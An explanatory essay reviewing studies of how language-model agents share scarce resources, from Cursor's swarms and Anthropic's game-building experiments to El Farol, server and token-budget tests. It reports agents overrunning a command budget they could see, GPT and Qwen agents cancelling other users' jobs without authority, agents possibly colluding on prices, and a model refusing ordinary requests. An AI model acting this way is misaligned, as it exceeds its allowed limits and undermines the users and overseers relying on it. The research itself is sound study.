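Cursor's first multi-agent system had no supervisor. According to Lin, each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without taking it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. A lease, which expires unless its holder renews it, would have freed the unreleased locks, but much of the waiting would have remained.

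Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency. It was simpler and more robust, but Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, reports that it "didn't eliminate confusion". The agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, because none of them was responsible for the whole project.

Cursor's final design uses a hierarchy to divide the work but has no central agent to merge it. Planners split the project into tasks. Workers carry these out on their own copies of the code, without talking to one another, and resolve any conflicts themselves. The small check at the end remains, because Git, which stores the shared code, rejects a worker's changes if the shared version has changed since the worker last updated its copy. The system peaked at about 1,000 saved changes an hour during a week in which agents built most of a web browser.

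To reach that speed, Cursor had to accept some errors. When it required every change to be correct, one small mistake could halt the whole system because many agents tried to fix it and got in one another's way. After Cursor dropped this rule, the error rate stayed low and steady. Lin suggests a final clean-up before release. This works for code because agents can repair it later, but a probe can't exceed its power limit and fix the problem afterwards.

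Lin describes one company's trial and error, not a controlled comparison. Anthropic varied the model and the number of agents more systematically. It gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents a shared forum, a shared code repository and 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. It measured how many proposed changes the agents merged and how much they worked on one another's files.

In the 80-agent swarms, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because they rarely touched one another's files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged a large part of their work. A high merge rate can therefore mean either that agents have learned to work together or that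 they are avoiding one another's files.

Anthropic also tried giving the agents fixed roles, or making one of them CEO. Neither made much difference, which seems to contradict Cursor's experience. But all the games were bad, so the experiment could hardly have shown that a hierarchy led to a better product.

Behaving alike may have helped Anthropic's agents collude on prices, but it can also cause conflicts. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together named their code branch "mvp-game-loop".

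### When sharing discoveries helps

Communication can also help agents build on one another's discoveries. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of identical agents with the same number of agents working alone. The teams had no leader or assigned roles. Members posted results and failures in a shared log, and each claimed a separate approach by creating a numbered folder. The file system lets only one agent create a given folder, so two agents could not claim the same one.

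The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 because newer models solve the games too easily to show a difference.

| Team size | Solved by the team | Solved by at least one of as many independent agents | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

The gains came from a few of the 25 games. In one game, all 64 attempts by single agents failed, but teams of five succeeded 65 percent of the time. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but matching their results by adding independent agents would have taken about four to five times as many tokens as the teams used.

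Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a problem has several stages, and agent i needs time Xᵢⱼ for stage j. Independent agents finish when the fastest one has completed every stage alone, while a team can use the fastest agent at each stage:

T(independent) = minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ, T(team) = Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ.

For example, one agent might need 1 hour for the first stage and 5 for the second, and another might need 4 and 2. Each takes 6 hours alone. If they share results, they need 1 + 2 = 3 hours.

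The model also predicts no benefit from communication when there is only one stage, because the two times are then equal. The agents also need to know when a stage is complete, which requires a score they can check as they go. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where such feedback is often incomplete, two communicating agents succeeded on 60.7 percent of tasks, while at least one of two independent agents succeeded on 62.4 percent. The advantage of communication also shrinks if all the agents copy the same approach, because they are no longer making separate attempts.

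Teams also need enough time or computing power to make up for the initial effort of coordinating. In a task to compress an image classifier, a team of four was behind for about the first hour. After 96 hours its classifier took up 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best known human design. When Park and colleagues cut each agent's allowance to a fifth on two of the puzzle games, teams of five did worse than one agent with the same total allowance.

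Splitting a large team into smaller ones can produce a better result. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents share findings on a forum. On all four tasks where they tried large teams, the best of ten separate teams of ten scored 8 to 30 percent higher than one team of 100. They suggest that copying makes a large team settle on one solution. However, they ran the large teams only a few times, and the forum's index did not list every post in teams of that size.

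Wang and colleagues also tested teams of ten in which a manager assigned all the work. On the three tasks compared, these teams did worse than teams without a manager, and even worse than independent agents. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. But the researchers removed the forum when they added the manager, which may explain some of the loss. Teams with both a manager and a forum might have done better.

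Neither study shows that agents can divide a scarce resource. Each agent in Wang and colleagues' teams had its own workspace, and each agent in Park and colleagues' main test had its own allowance of moves. Finding out whether agents can share a limited supply requires separate tests in which one agent's use leaves less for the others.

### The cost of talk

Messages between agents can use up much of what coordination saves. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) describes a small software company that let its coding agents message one another with very few restrictions. In eight days they sent about 7,800 messages. From 1 to 8 November, turns started by another agent's message accounted for 57 percent of the company's spending on Claude, and turns started by a person for about 20 percent.

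The messages may be short, but the model also has to process the receiving agent's context. In half of these turns, that context was about 500,000 tokens or more. The number of possible conversations also grows much faster than the team, from 45 pairs among ten agents to 4,950 among a hundred.

Some of the messages that made up the 57 percent passed on necessary work. SoluTerminal says that some agents were just repeating things to others, but does not estimate how much was wasted this way.

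Talk also slowed the work. Merged changes fell from 33 a day to about 12, and the median time from first saving a change to merging it rose from 1.1 hours to 13.6. An internal review attributed the slowdown to agents waiting for another agent's permission and to a shared branch that was frozen about 37 percent of the time. A disk failure and a day of filming in the same week may also have contributed.

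More central structure had not worked for the company either. Its earlier workflow engine, which had many fixed roles and hand-offs, completed none of its 69 tasks in October, while agents working outside it merged 195 changes. SoluTerminal deleted the engine. On 11 November it also switched agents to taking a lock when they need time on shared machines, instead of asking another agent. It was too early to measure the effect.

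Cursor had moved in the opposite direction, from a lock to optimistic concurrency, but the shared resources were different. Cursor's lock protected a file, which agents can copy and merge later. SoluTerminal's lock protects the capacity to run heavy jobs. If too many start at once, the machine slows down or fails, and checking the results afterward is too late to prevent that.

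## Can well-informed components keep to a shared limit without an arbiter?

SoluTerminal's lock keeps its agents from starting too many heavy jobs at once. Without it or another arbiter, the agents would have to rely on their own judgment to stay within the machine's capacity.

Components that are each informed of a shared limit can still exceed it together. If the probe's heater, drill and camera all detect at minute 0 that nothing is running, each can correctly calculate that the supply has room for it, but when all three start, they trip the supply.

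Supporters of the fourth view can reply that intelligent components would foresee this and hold back. In 2026, several research groups tested whether language-model agents do.

### Language models as dining philosophers

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari had five copies of one model play the dining philosophers. Each agent could see whether its two forks were free, and could take the left fork, take the right one, put down what it held, or wait. An agent with both forks ate automatically and put them back. The researchers described deadlock in the instructions and asked the agents to avoid it. All five moved at the same time, for up to 30 steps, and could not talk to each other.

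| Player | Runs | Runs that deadlocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 74–97% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 59–88% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 48–86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 34–74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 11–47% |
| Random moves | 30 | 13% | 5–30% |

Newer models have replaced all five, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. They are also too imprecise to rank the models. GPT-5.2's interval overlaps the one for random moves, although its philosophers ate about 50 percent more meals than those moving at random.

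Random moves probably did best because copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same position. If all five take their left fork in the first step, they deadlock, and random players seldom all make the same move. When the agents took turns, so that each could see the moves before its own, GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama never deadlocked.

"Deadlock" has a broad meaning in these figures. A run counts as one as soon as the agents hold every fork and nobody has two, although an agent could still put its fork back. Runs that reach the 30-step limit without enough meals can count too. Because of this second rule, Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60 percent of runs even when its agents took turns. In those runs, they spent more than a third of their moves waiting. Hasan and BusiReddyGari don't seem to have applied the rule evenly, since random players who took turns averaged only 1.4 meals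 per run among the five of them, yet none of their runs counted as deadlocks.

The more useful results come from changing the rules for the worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Change | Runs | Runs that deadlocked | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90% | 0.27 |
| One round of messages before each move | 30 | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
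| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two sometimes | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| A rule on which fork to take first | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |

With 20 runs, a result of 0 percent is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 percent, but chance can't explain a drop from 90 percent.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari think one round of messages was too few for the agents to settle on different roles. In a single round, all five announce their plans at once and then act, so none of them can respond if another changes its plan. With three rounds, the agents did what they had announced 76 percent of the time, which was apparently enough. The three-round discussions took four to five times as many calls to the model.

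The rule on forks added no overhead. Even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, so some neighbours both reach first for the fork between them. The one who misses it waits without holding a fork, which prevents the circular wait that causes deadlock. The rule produced the most meals of any arrangement in the study but shared them least equally, and it still allows starvation.

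When the group grew from five philosophers to ten, with no other change, Gemini's deadlock rate fell to 10 percent. A deadlock requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely with ten philosophers than with five.

### The El Farol problem

Many components must repeatedly decide whether to draw on a shared supply. Economists study this as the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe. In the version W. Brian Arthur published in 1994, people decide independently each week whether to go to the bar, which is enjoyable only if it isn't too full. If everybody expects a quiet night, everybody goes and the bar is packed, so a forecast that they all share and act on turns out wrong.

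In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran this game 43 times with groups of three or four language-model agents, for 30 to 100 rounds each time. In each round, an agent either requested one unit of a resource or held back. It gained a point if it requested and total requests stayed within capacity, or if it held back and total requests exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents knew the capacity, the group size and the totals from the last five to ten rounds, but could not communicate.

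With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, while smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8 percent. If each agent had flipped a coin to decide whether to request the resource, they would have overloaded it 31.25 percent of the time, since three or more agents make a request in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes.

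Mori and Johnson attribute this to similar reasoning. If each of N agents requests with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, the variance of the total is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If four agents each request the resource half the time, the variance in the number of requests is 1 when they decide independently and 4 when they always decide alike. When they always decide alike, either all four request it or none does, so they overload it in half of the rounds, compared with 31 percent when they decide independently.

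Similar reasoning can't fully explain the 72.5 percent, though. An overload takes at least three requests, so a group that averages two requests per round can overload in at most two rounds out of three. The large models must also have requested too often. The scoring gave them little reason to stop. When three agents request a resource meant for two, any one of them can end the overload by holding back, but it still loses a point, because holding back scores only during an overload.

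The comparison between large and small models is also weak. Mori and Johnson gave the agents personalities and added randomness to some of their decisions, and they warn that both may have differed between the large and small models. Personality had a large effect. In groups of three large-model agents sharing a resource with a capacity of one, cautious agents overloaded it in 25 percent of rounds and optimistic agents in 89 percent.

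The 72.5 percent figure also conflicts with another result in the paper, if both describe the same runs. At that rate, the average agent must have made a request during an overload in at least 54 percent of all rounds. But Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models in a category of 42 agents that averages 21 percent. Those 19 alone would bring the category's average to at least 24 percent.

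Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, varied the capacity from one to six units for a group of seven agents. They ran on very small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model read the recent totals and predicted the next one, which the experiment's software turned into a probability f that there would be room. An agent with disposition p then requested with probability

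pf + (1 − p)(1 − f).

If the forecast gives an 80 percent chance of room, an agent with p = 1 follows it and requests 80 percent of the time, while an agent with p = 0 does the opposite and requests 20 percent of the time. In the more sophisticated groups, the agents ran on different models and adjusted their dispositions as they learned what scored well. In the most sophisticated groups, they also formed alliances with agents of similar disposition.

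Johnson compared them with agents that request at random, each with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. By the binomial formula, seven such agents overload the resource in 26 to 36 percent of rounds, depending on the capacity. The sophisticated groups did worse than the random agents when the capacity was below about half the number of agents. With a capacity of one, the groups with alliances overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds. When the capacity was well above half the number of agents, overloads almost disappeared.

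With alliances, the agents usually split into three that followed the forecast, three that opposed it and one on its own. When one side made requests, the other mostly held back, so demand stayed around three or four units whatever the capacity was. That demand overloads a capacity of one or two units but fits easily within five or six.

Sophistication in this study therefore means variety, learning and alliances, so it is a poor measure of how well a modern model reasons. The comparison also favours the random agents, because their probability was set using the capacity and group size, which the other agents did not know. Together, the two studies are good evidence that cleverer agents don't automatically avoid overload, but weak evidence that cleverness causes it.

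### Two servers and nine jobs

In October 2026, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari ran a more tightly controlled test with newer models, described in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). Sixteen agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. In every round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. B could process two jobs per round. A was down for the first two rounds, then recovered and could process six. If a server received too many jobs, it accepted some at random and rejected the rest. Each agent's instructions were to finish its own job.

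The agents also received a capacity report, but it was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as unavailable after A had recovered. In one test, twelve agents had tried only B when A recovered. With the basic instructions, or with a reminder of rules they already had, the agents never chose A in 1,152 decisions. Ezaki and colleagues then added a 69-word description of how A could recover. When the report also showed the age of each figure, 58 percent of GPT-6 Luna agents and 99 percent of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried A.

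Luna, the model that responded less strongly, finished more work. Its agents used both servers and completed 7.5 of the 8 jobs possible in that round. Haiku's agents nearly all crowded onto server A and completed 6.1.

Extra information could also slow a group down when neither server had failed. In this version, some groups of Luna agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 agents first chose A, which accepted six. The ten rejected agents saw that B had been idle and all moved there. B accepted two, and the remaining eight went back to A. Groups that could not see these counts mostly kept trying A and finished sooner.

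The main test began with nine jobs left and one round to go. All nine agents received the same message, which said that A had just processed a job. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs finished is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

If seven of nine agents send their requests to A and two send theirs to B, eight jobs get finished. If all nine choose A, only six get finished and B is idle. An agent that expected the other eight to choose A would do better to choose B, where it would certainly succeed, than A, where its chance would be 6 in 9. But if all nine reasoned this way, they would all choose B and only two jobs would get finished.

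Agents that have the same information and can't communicate could divide their requests between the servers by choosing at random. If each picks server A with a probability of about 74 percent, they finish 7.40 jobs on average, the most they can achieve when all choose independently with the same probability. None of the five models reached this average. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and finished about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but sent too many requests to B and finished 4.88.

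Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's message, without telling the agents what to do with it. In some groups every agent received the same number, and in others each agent received a different one. The table gives the average number of jobs finished by 24 groups in each condition.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
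| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last two columns are strong evidence that identical reasoning caused the loss. Across all groups, the agents received the same set of messages in both conditions, and only the grouping differed. Sol's agents chose A 160 times out of 216 when everyone in a group had the same number and 158 times when the numbers differed. But when the number was the same, whole groups tended to choose the same server. In an earlier test, Sol's agents never chose B when their number was below 0.7 and usually chose it when the number was higher.

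Whether this remedy works depends on the model. Haiku's agents ignored the numbers. Opus was not part of this comparison, but in an earlier test it refused a third of the requests that contained such a number. Telling agents how many others were waiting did not reliably help either. Haiku's agents still all chose A, and Luna's shifted towards A with one report layout and away from it with another.

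An explicit rule worked better, provided it covered every agent. When the instructions sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and all others to A, Sol and Haiku followed them exactly and finished 7.46 jobs. When agents with numbers of 0.22 or above could choose freely, Haiku still improved, but Luna got worse because more than half of its free agents also went to B.

Even the complete rule fell short of eight, because the number of agents who draw a low number varies from group to group. Reaching eight every time requires a fixed assignment, such as sending agents 1 to 7 to A and agents 8 and 9 to B. Whoever makes that assignment has to know which jobs are waiting and how much each server can handle, and is then doing most of what a planner does.

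Identical choices are not always wasteful. When six jobs were left instead of nine, or when a second round was to follow, Haiku's agents again all chose A and lost nothing. The test covers only two servers and agents that could not talk to each other. The models' answers to the same message also varied somewhat between dates.

### When asking for too much pays

Ezaki's agents would all have gained from spreading out. In other cases, a component gets more for itself by exceeding its share. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with a "race for compute" among five AI services that generate images, text, video, code and speech. They share a server with 20 teraflops of computing power, and each may ask for between 2 and 8. If the requests add up to more than 20, the server cuts every request by the factor

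(20 / total requested)².

The square makes the penalty severe, because the server then delivers less than it could.

| One service asks for | The other four each ask for | The one receives | The others each receive | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 11.1 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

A service receives the most by asking for 8, whatever the others do. If all five ask for 8, each receives half of what it would have received if all five had asked for 4.

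Huang and colleagues tried three sets of instructions. The first put the service's own quality first and avoiding the cuts second, the second reversed the order, and the third stated both goals without ranking them. After every round, the agents learned what each had received and how large the cut had been. The last two versions led to smaller cuts than the first, but none eliminated them. Some agents kept their requests high and left others to reduce theirs. Each version ran for five rounds and three repetitions, too few to show how much the wording matters.

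Dividing the server by max-min fairness would remove the incentive to request too much. A service that requested 8 while the others requested at least 4 would still receive 4. But a program would then be dividing the server, rather than the services doing so themselves.

### A budget that nobody owns

The agents in the race at least had conflicting interests. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) studied agents that worked on the same task. Each team had a planner, an executor that ran commands and a verifier that checked the result, all running on GPT-6 Sol. Each team could run 20 commands in total.

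Heng compared several ways of protecting this budget. In some, the harness, the ordinary program that carries out the agents' actions, enforced a limit.

| Arrangement | Runs over budget | Commands run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Agents see the live count | 4 of 5 | median 29 |
| Harness refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | exactly 20 |
| Quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | at most 20 |

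Heng argues that a limit on a total needs an owner. Suppose two agents share a budget of 10 and have spent nothing. Each can correctly conclude that a purchase of 6 fits, but if both buy, they spend 12. Neither can work out the total from its own spending, so checking that spending more carefully doesn't help. Either something must track the total and refuse any purchase that would exceed the budget, or someone must divide the budget into quotas that each agent can check alone.

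This argument explains overspending when agents act at the same moment, but the teams overspent by more than that. If agents with an accurate live count had stopped at 20, simultaneous commands could have taken them over by only one or two. Their median was 29, so they kept running commands after they could see that the budget was used up. The count did restrain them, since the median without it was 70, but they treated the limit as something to take into account rather than as the fixed limit it was in the harness.

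Enforcement did not visibly harm the work. Teams with a harness that refused commands scored 0.87 out of 1 for progress on the task, against 0.86 for ordinary teams. Teams with quotas scored 0.96, but the comparison is not quite fair because Heng had removed one of their other checks.

Each arrangement had only five runs, all on one task with one model. Heng later tried another version of the live count, and four of five teams again went over the limit. Across both versions, eight of ten teams went over, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The count of zero for the harness is more certain, because the harness doesn't carry out a 21st command.

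That certainty depends on the harness counting the right thing. In Heng's first attempt, one of nine runs passed with a guard and one of nine without. The guard checked an internal tally that the task already kept within bounds, while the score depended on the number of shell commands, which ranged from 22 to 67 per team. Similarly, a guard on the probe could allow no more than two devices to run at once and still let the drill and the radio start together, which draw 110 watts.

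### Which failures more information can fix

Heng also tested missing information separately. In 40 tasks, an agent read a log of changes to a shared setting and had to name the version now in force. It got all 40 right when it could see the last entry, but 12 to 17 right when Heng hid that entry, which left three possible answers. More reasoning, a second agent to check the answer, and a majority vote among five attempts did not help. Adding one sentence that named the current version brought the score back to 40. The agents that never tried the recovered server also lacked information, and a short description of what could happen largely solved the problem for some models.

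Agents that reason identically need a different remedy, because giving them all the same fact can lead them all to make the same choice. In the experiments with forks and servers, it helped to distinguish the agents, such as by giving them positions in an order, different numbers or enough rounds of discussion to agree on roles. The El Farol results only partly fit this explanation, because some of those agents also requested too much on average.

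In the race for compute and the team with 20 commands, the agents knew the limit and received current figures on their usage. Better instructions and a visible count reduced overuse, but only a refusal or a quota reliably stopped it. Agents that serve different users would have even less reason to hold back than Heng's teams, which shared one task.

Refusing excess requests doesn't ensure that all the work gets done. Ezaki's servers also rejected requests they couldn't handle, and the agents still left a quarter of the capacity unused. On the probe, a switch that refuses any start above 100 watts would protect the supply, but the drill could still miss its chance if the heater and the camera started first. To avoid that, the camera needs to be told that the drill can't wait, and it needs a rule that requires it to give way.

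## Should the arbiter be a fixed program or a language model?

A rule that gives the drill priority over the camera exists only if somebody foresaw the conflict and wrote the rule. An arbiter that runs on a language model could instead read what each job is for and decide when the conflict arises.

The case for a fixed program is that it gives the same answer to the same inputs, needs almost no computation per decision, and can refuse requests. The harness that stopped Heng's teams at 20 commands did so in every run, and AgentRM's scheduler can end a hung turn without interpreting the work in it. A program is also much faster. Zakerian (2026), in *When Do LLM Agents Help?*, measured an average of 3 seconds per call to a small language model, which is far too slow for choosing the next task on a busy processor.

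The case for a language model is that people often give reasons instead of priority numbers. In one scenario from *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), four researchers share 100 million tokens overnight, but their jobs need 288 million.

| Researcher | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the researcher says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 tests | 72 million | A launch decision on Monday depends on them, and every gap will raise questions |
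| Viktor | 10 experiments | 54 million | They are for a paper, and the later ones add less |
| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | They refresh a dashboard, and he can do without some |
| Rosa | 2 stages of a build | 90 million | The experiment that needs it has no date yet, and Friday is fine |

Most readers would put Nadia first and Rosa last. All of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's experiments would together use 99 million tokens. By the study's scoring, the first five experiments are worth about four fifths as much as all ten. A program given only the job sizes can't work this out.

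### One token budget for 4 to 16 users

Paliskara and colleagues compared three ways of handling such requests:

- Coordinator: a single agent receives every user's request and decides for all of them.
- Silent team: each user has an agent, and the agents can't communicate.
- Talking team: each user has an agent, and the agents can send one another messages.

They ran 25 scenarios with 4, 8 or 16 users, normally 20 times for each arrangement. Every job had a value that matched the user's stated reasons, but the agents could not see it. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best possible total.

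| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Talking team | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

In these scenarios, all the jobs start by themselves within 25 minutes and take about 900 minutes to finish. In the example with Nadia and the others, the jobs together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so if no agent steps in, the budget runs out after about five hours, when most jobs are only a third done. Somebody has to cancel or pause jobs early, but each agent works for a user who wants their own jobs to run.

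Larger teams scored lower. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action on the jobs fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82 to 25 percent. The lower scores were associated with lower participation, later starts and especially spending on jobs that never finished. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for the shared budget.

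The tools let any agent cancel any job, and GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without the owners' agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. The counts rely on a language model to judge whether the owner had agreed, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so many of the cuts probably helped the group. But the agents that made them had no authority over other people's work. An arbiter that the users have accepted could make the same cuts legitimately.

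These results are strong evidence that the agents needed an arbiter, but they don't show that it should be a language model, because none of the arrangements had a program choose the jobs. The best possible total was calculated by a program that knew the hidden values and checked every combination of jobs. The Opus 5 coordinator had to infer the values from what users wrote, and it fell more than a third short of that total. The scores don't show how much of the shortfall came from misjudging the jobs and how much from poor arithmetic or acting too late.

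### Team leads and explicit rules

Users may each want an agent of their own, so the researchers also added a team lead, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. In one version, only the lead could change jobs; in the other, it only advised, and every agent kept its tools. Both versions beat the team without a lead at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points.

When the lead was given an extra instruction to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources used, both versions also beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, though not in the largest groups. Since an advisory lead could do this, the agents seem mainly to have needed a decision to follow rather than someone to enforce it. Their users had told them to go along with the lead.

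However, the comparison gives the leads an advantage. Even without the extra instruction, a lead's brief was to put the budget "where it does the most good per token" and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's brief ended with "Do your best for everyone." A coordinator with the lead's brief might have done as well. Ranking strictly by value is also less fair, and the instruction included a warning that some users might get nothing.

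A lead without good instructions can make things worse. In the study's "merge queue" setting, four users each want a code change merged before a release, and their agents share one or two machines that test the changes. In the hardest of three scenarios, the changes need 130 minutes on a single machine but 105 minutes remain, so one change has to miss the release. The table shows the value merged in that scenario as a percentage of the best possible.

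| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Talking team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead, no further guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the release manager's order | 97% | 67% |
| Same, with an instruction to drop the last change | 83% | 95% |
| Same, with a lead as well | 95% | 96% |

The biggest improvements came from a fixed ranking set by a person. Across all three scenarios, teams with a lead, the ranking and the instruction to drop the last change averaged 97 percent for both models, compared with 92 and 93 percent for the coordinators. The coordinators did not know the ranking, so the gap is better evidence for clear rules than for teams. The last three arrangements ran only four or five times per scenario, too few to show which is best.

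With clear instructions, teams also did better than the coordinator in a simulated clinic with a full calendar. To see an urgent patient, the clinic had to move a routine appointment. Each caller had an agent, for a total of 17 to 52 agents per scenario. A case succeeded if the urgent patient got an appointment by the deadline and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
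|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| Talking team | 70.5% | 65.3% |
| Talking team with three extra instructions | 95.3% | 91.8% |

Many of the failures came from how agents used what they knew. Sonnet 5 agents often offered a waiting-list place or self-care advice, and Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The instructions told agents to offer urgent patients only a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. The coordinators in the table didn't have these instructions, so they might also have done better with them.

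In the study's fourth setting, a very simple program helped more than a lead. Groups of users shared a food order or a travel booking, and one user made a particular request, such as for only a side dish. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the final order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before receiving it. The researchers reran failed attempts with different changes and counted how many honoured the request.

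| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only the lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| A program blocks the order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The program does not have to understand the request. It only has to make sure that the agent sees it before ordering.

### Central and peer-to-peer teams

Paliskara and colleagues' agents served users with competing aims. Central direction has a more mixed record when all the agents work on one task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving each arrangement a similar computing budget. In centrally directed teams, one agent divided the work and checked the results. In peer-to-peer teams, the agents discussed the work until they agreed. The table shows how each kind of team performed relative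 to a single agent.

| Task | Central team | Peer-to-peer team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Whether the task could be divided mattered more than whether the team was central or peer-to-peer. Several agents can research different parts of a financial question at once, but making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, so dividing the work mostly adds messages. Overheads were also similar, with central teams using 285 percent of the resources of a single agent and peer-to-peer teams using 263 percent.

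The study's best-known argument for a central agent is that it limits how much errors are amplified. Agents that worked separately, with nobody comparing their answers, amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central agent amplified them 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. Checking by a central agent probably does catch mistakes, but the larger figures exaggerate the effect on the final result. The study also used models from 2025 and earlier, and its agents were not competing for a scarce resource.

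### Leaving the arithmetic to an algorithm

An arbiter has to judge what each job is worth and then calculate the best way to divide the resource. A language model can make the judgment and leave the calculation to an algorithm.

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, tested this on 150 programming tasks. A group of agents worked through four phases: planning, breaking the problem down, writing the code and revising it. For the main comparison, they could spend half of what they would have spent without a limit. In the direct version, a model read the description and split the budget itself. In ZEBRA, the same model only estimated how much each phase could contribute and how many tokens it would need to reach about 50 and 90 percent of its potential. ZEBRA then fitted a curve to each phase,

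f(x) = a(1 − e^(−bx)),

where x is the money spent on the phase, a is the most it can contribute, and b is how quickly extra money stops helping. An algorithm divides the budget so that the next small amount would add equally to every phase that receives any. If it would add more to one phase than to another, moving money between them would improve the total.

Suppose planning has a = 0.4 and b = 1, revision has a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, and there are 6 cents to spend. An equal split gives a total of 0.38 + 0.53 = 0.91. The algorithm allocates 1.7 cents to planning and 4.3 to revision, which raises the total to 0.33 + 0.65 = 0.98.

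The version of ZEBRA that did best at half budget multiplies the phases' contributions instead of adding them, because one bad phase can spoil the rest. It kept 94.4 percent of the quality that the agents achieved without a limit, compared with 88.1 percent when the model split the budget directly. The gap came from the medium and hard tasks, since the two methods did about equally well on easy ones.

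Much of the gain came from the calculation. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen gave the model the finished curves and had it do the division, the score fell by about 4 points. Independent random errors of around 50 percent in the estimates made little difference, but errors of the same size that tended to go in the same direction for every phase removed the advantage.

A rule with no language model gave each phase the share of the budget that the phase had used, on average, in earlier runs without a limit. This rule beat the direct split and came within about one point of ZEBRA's best version. But it needs records of earlier runs, so a model's estimates are most useful for new work.

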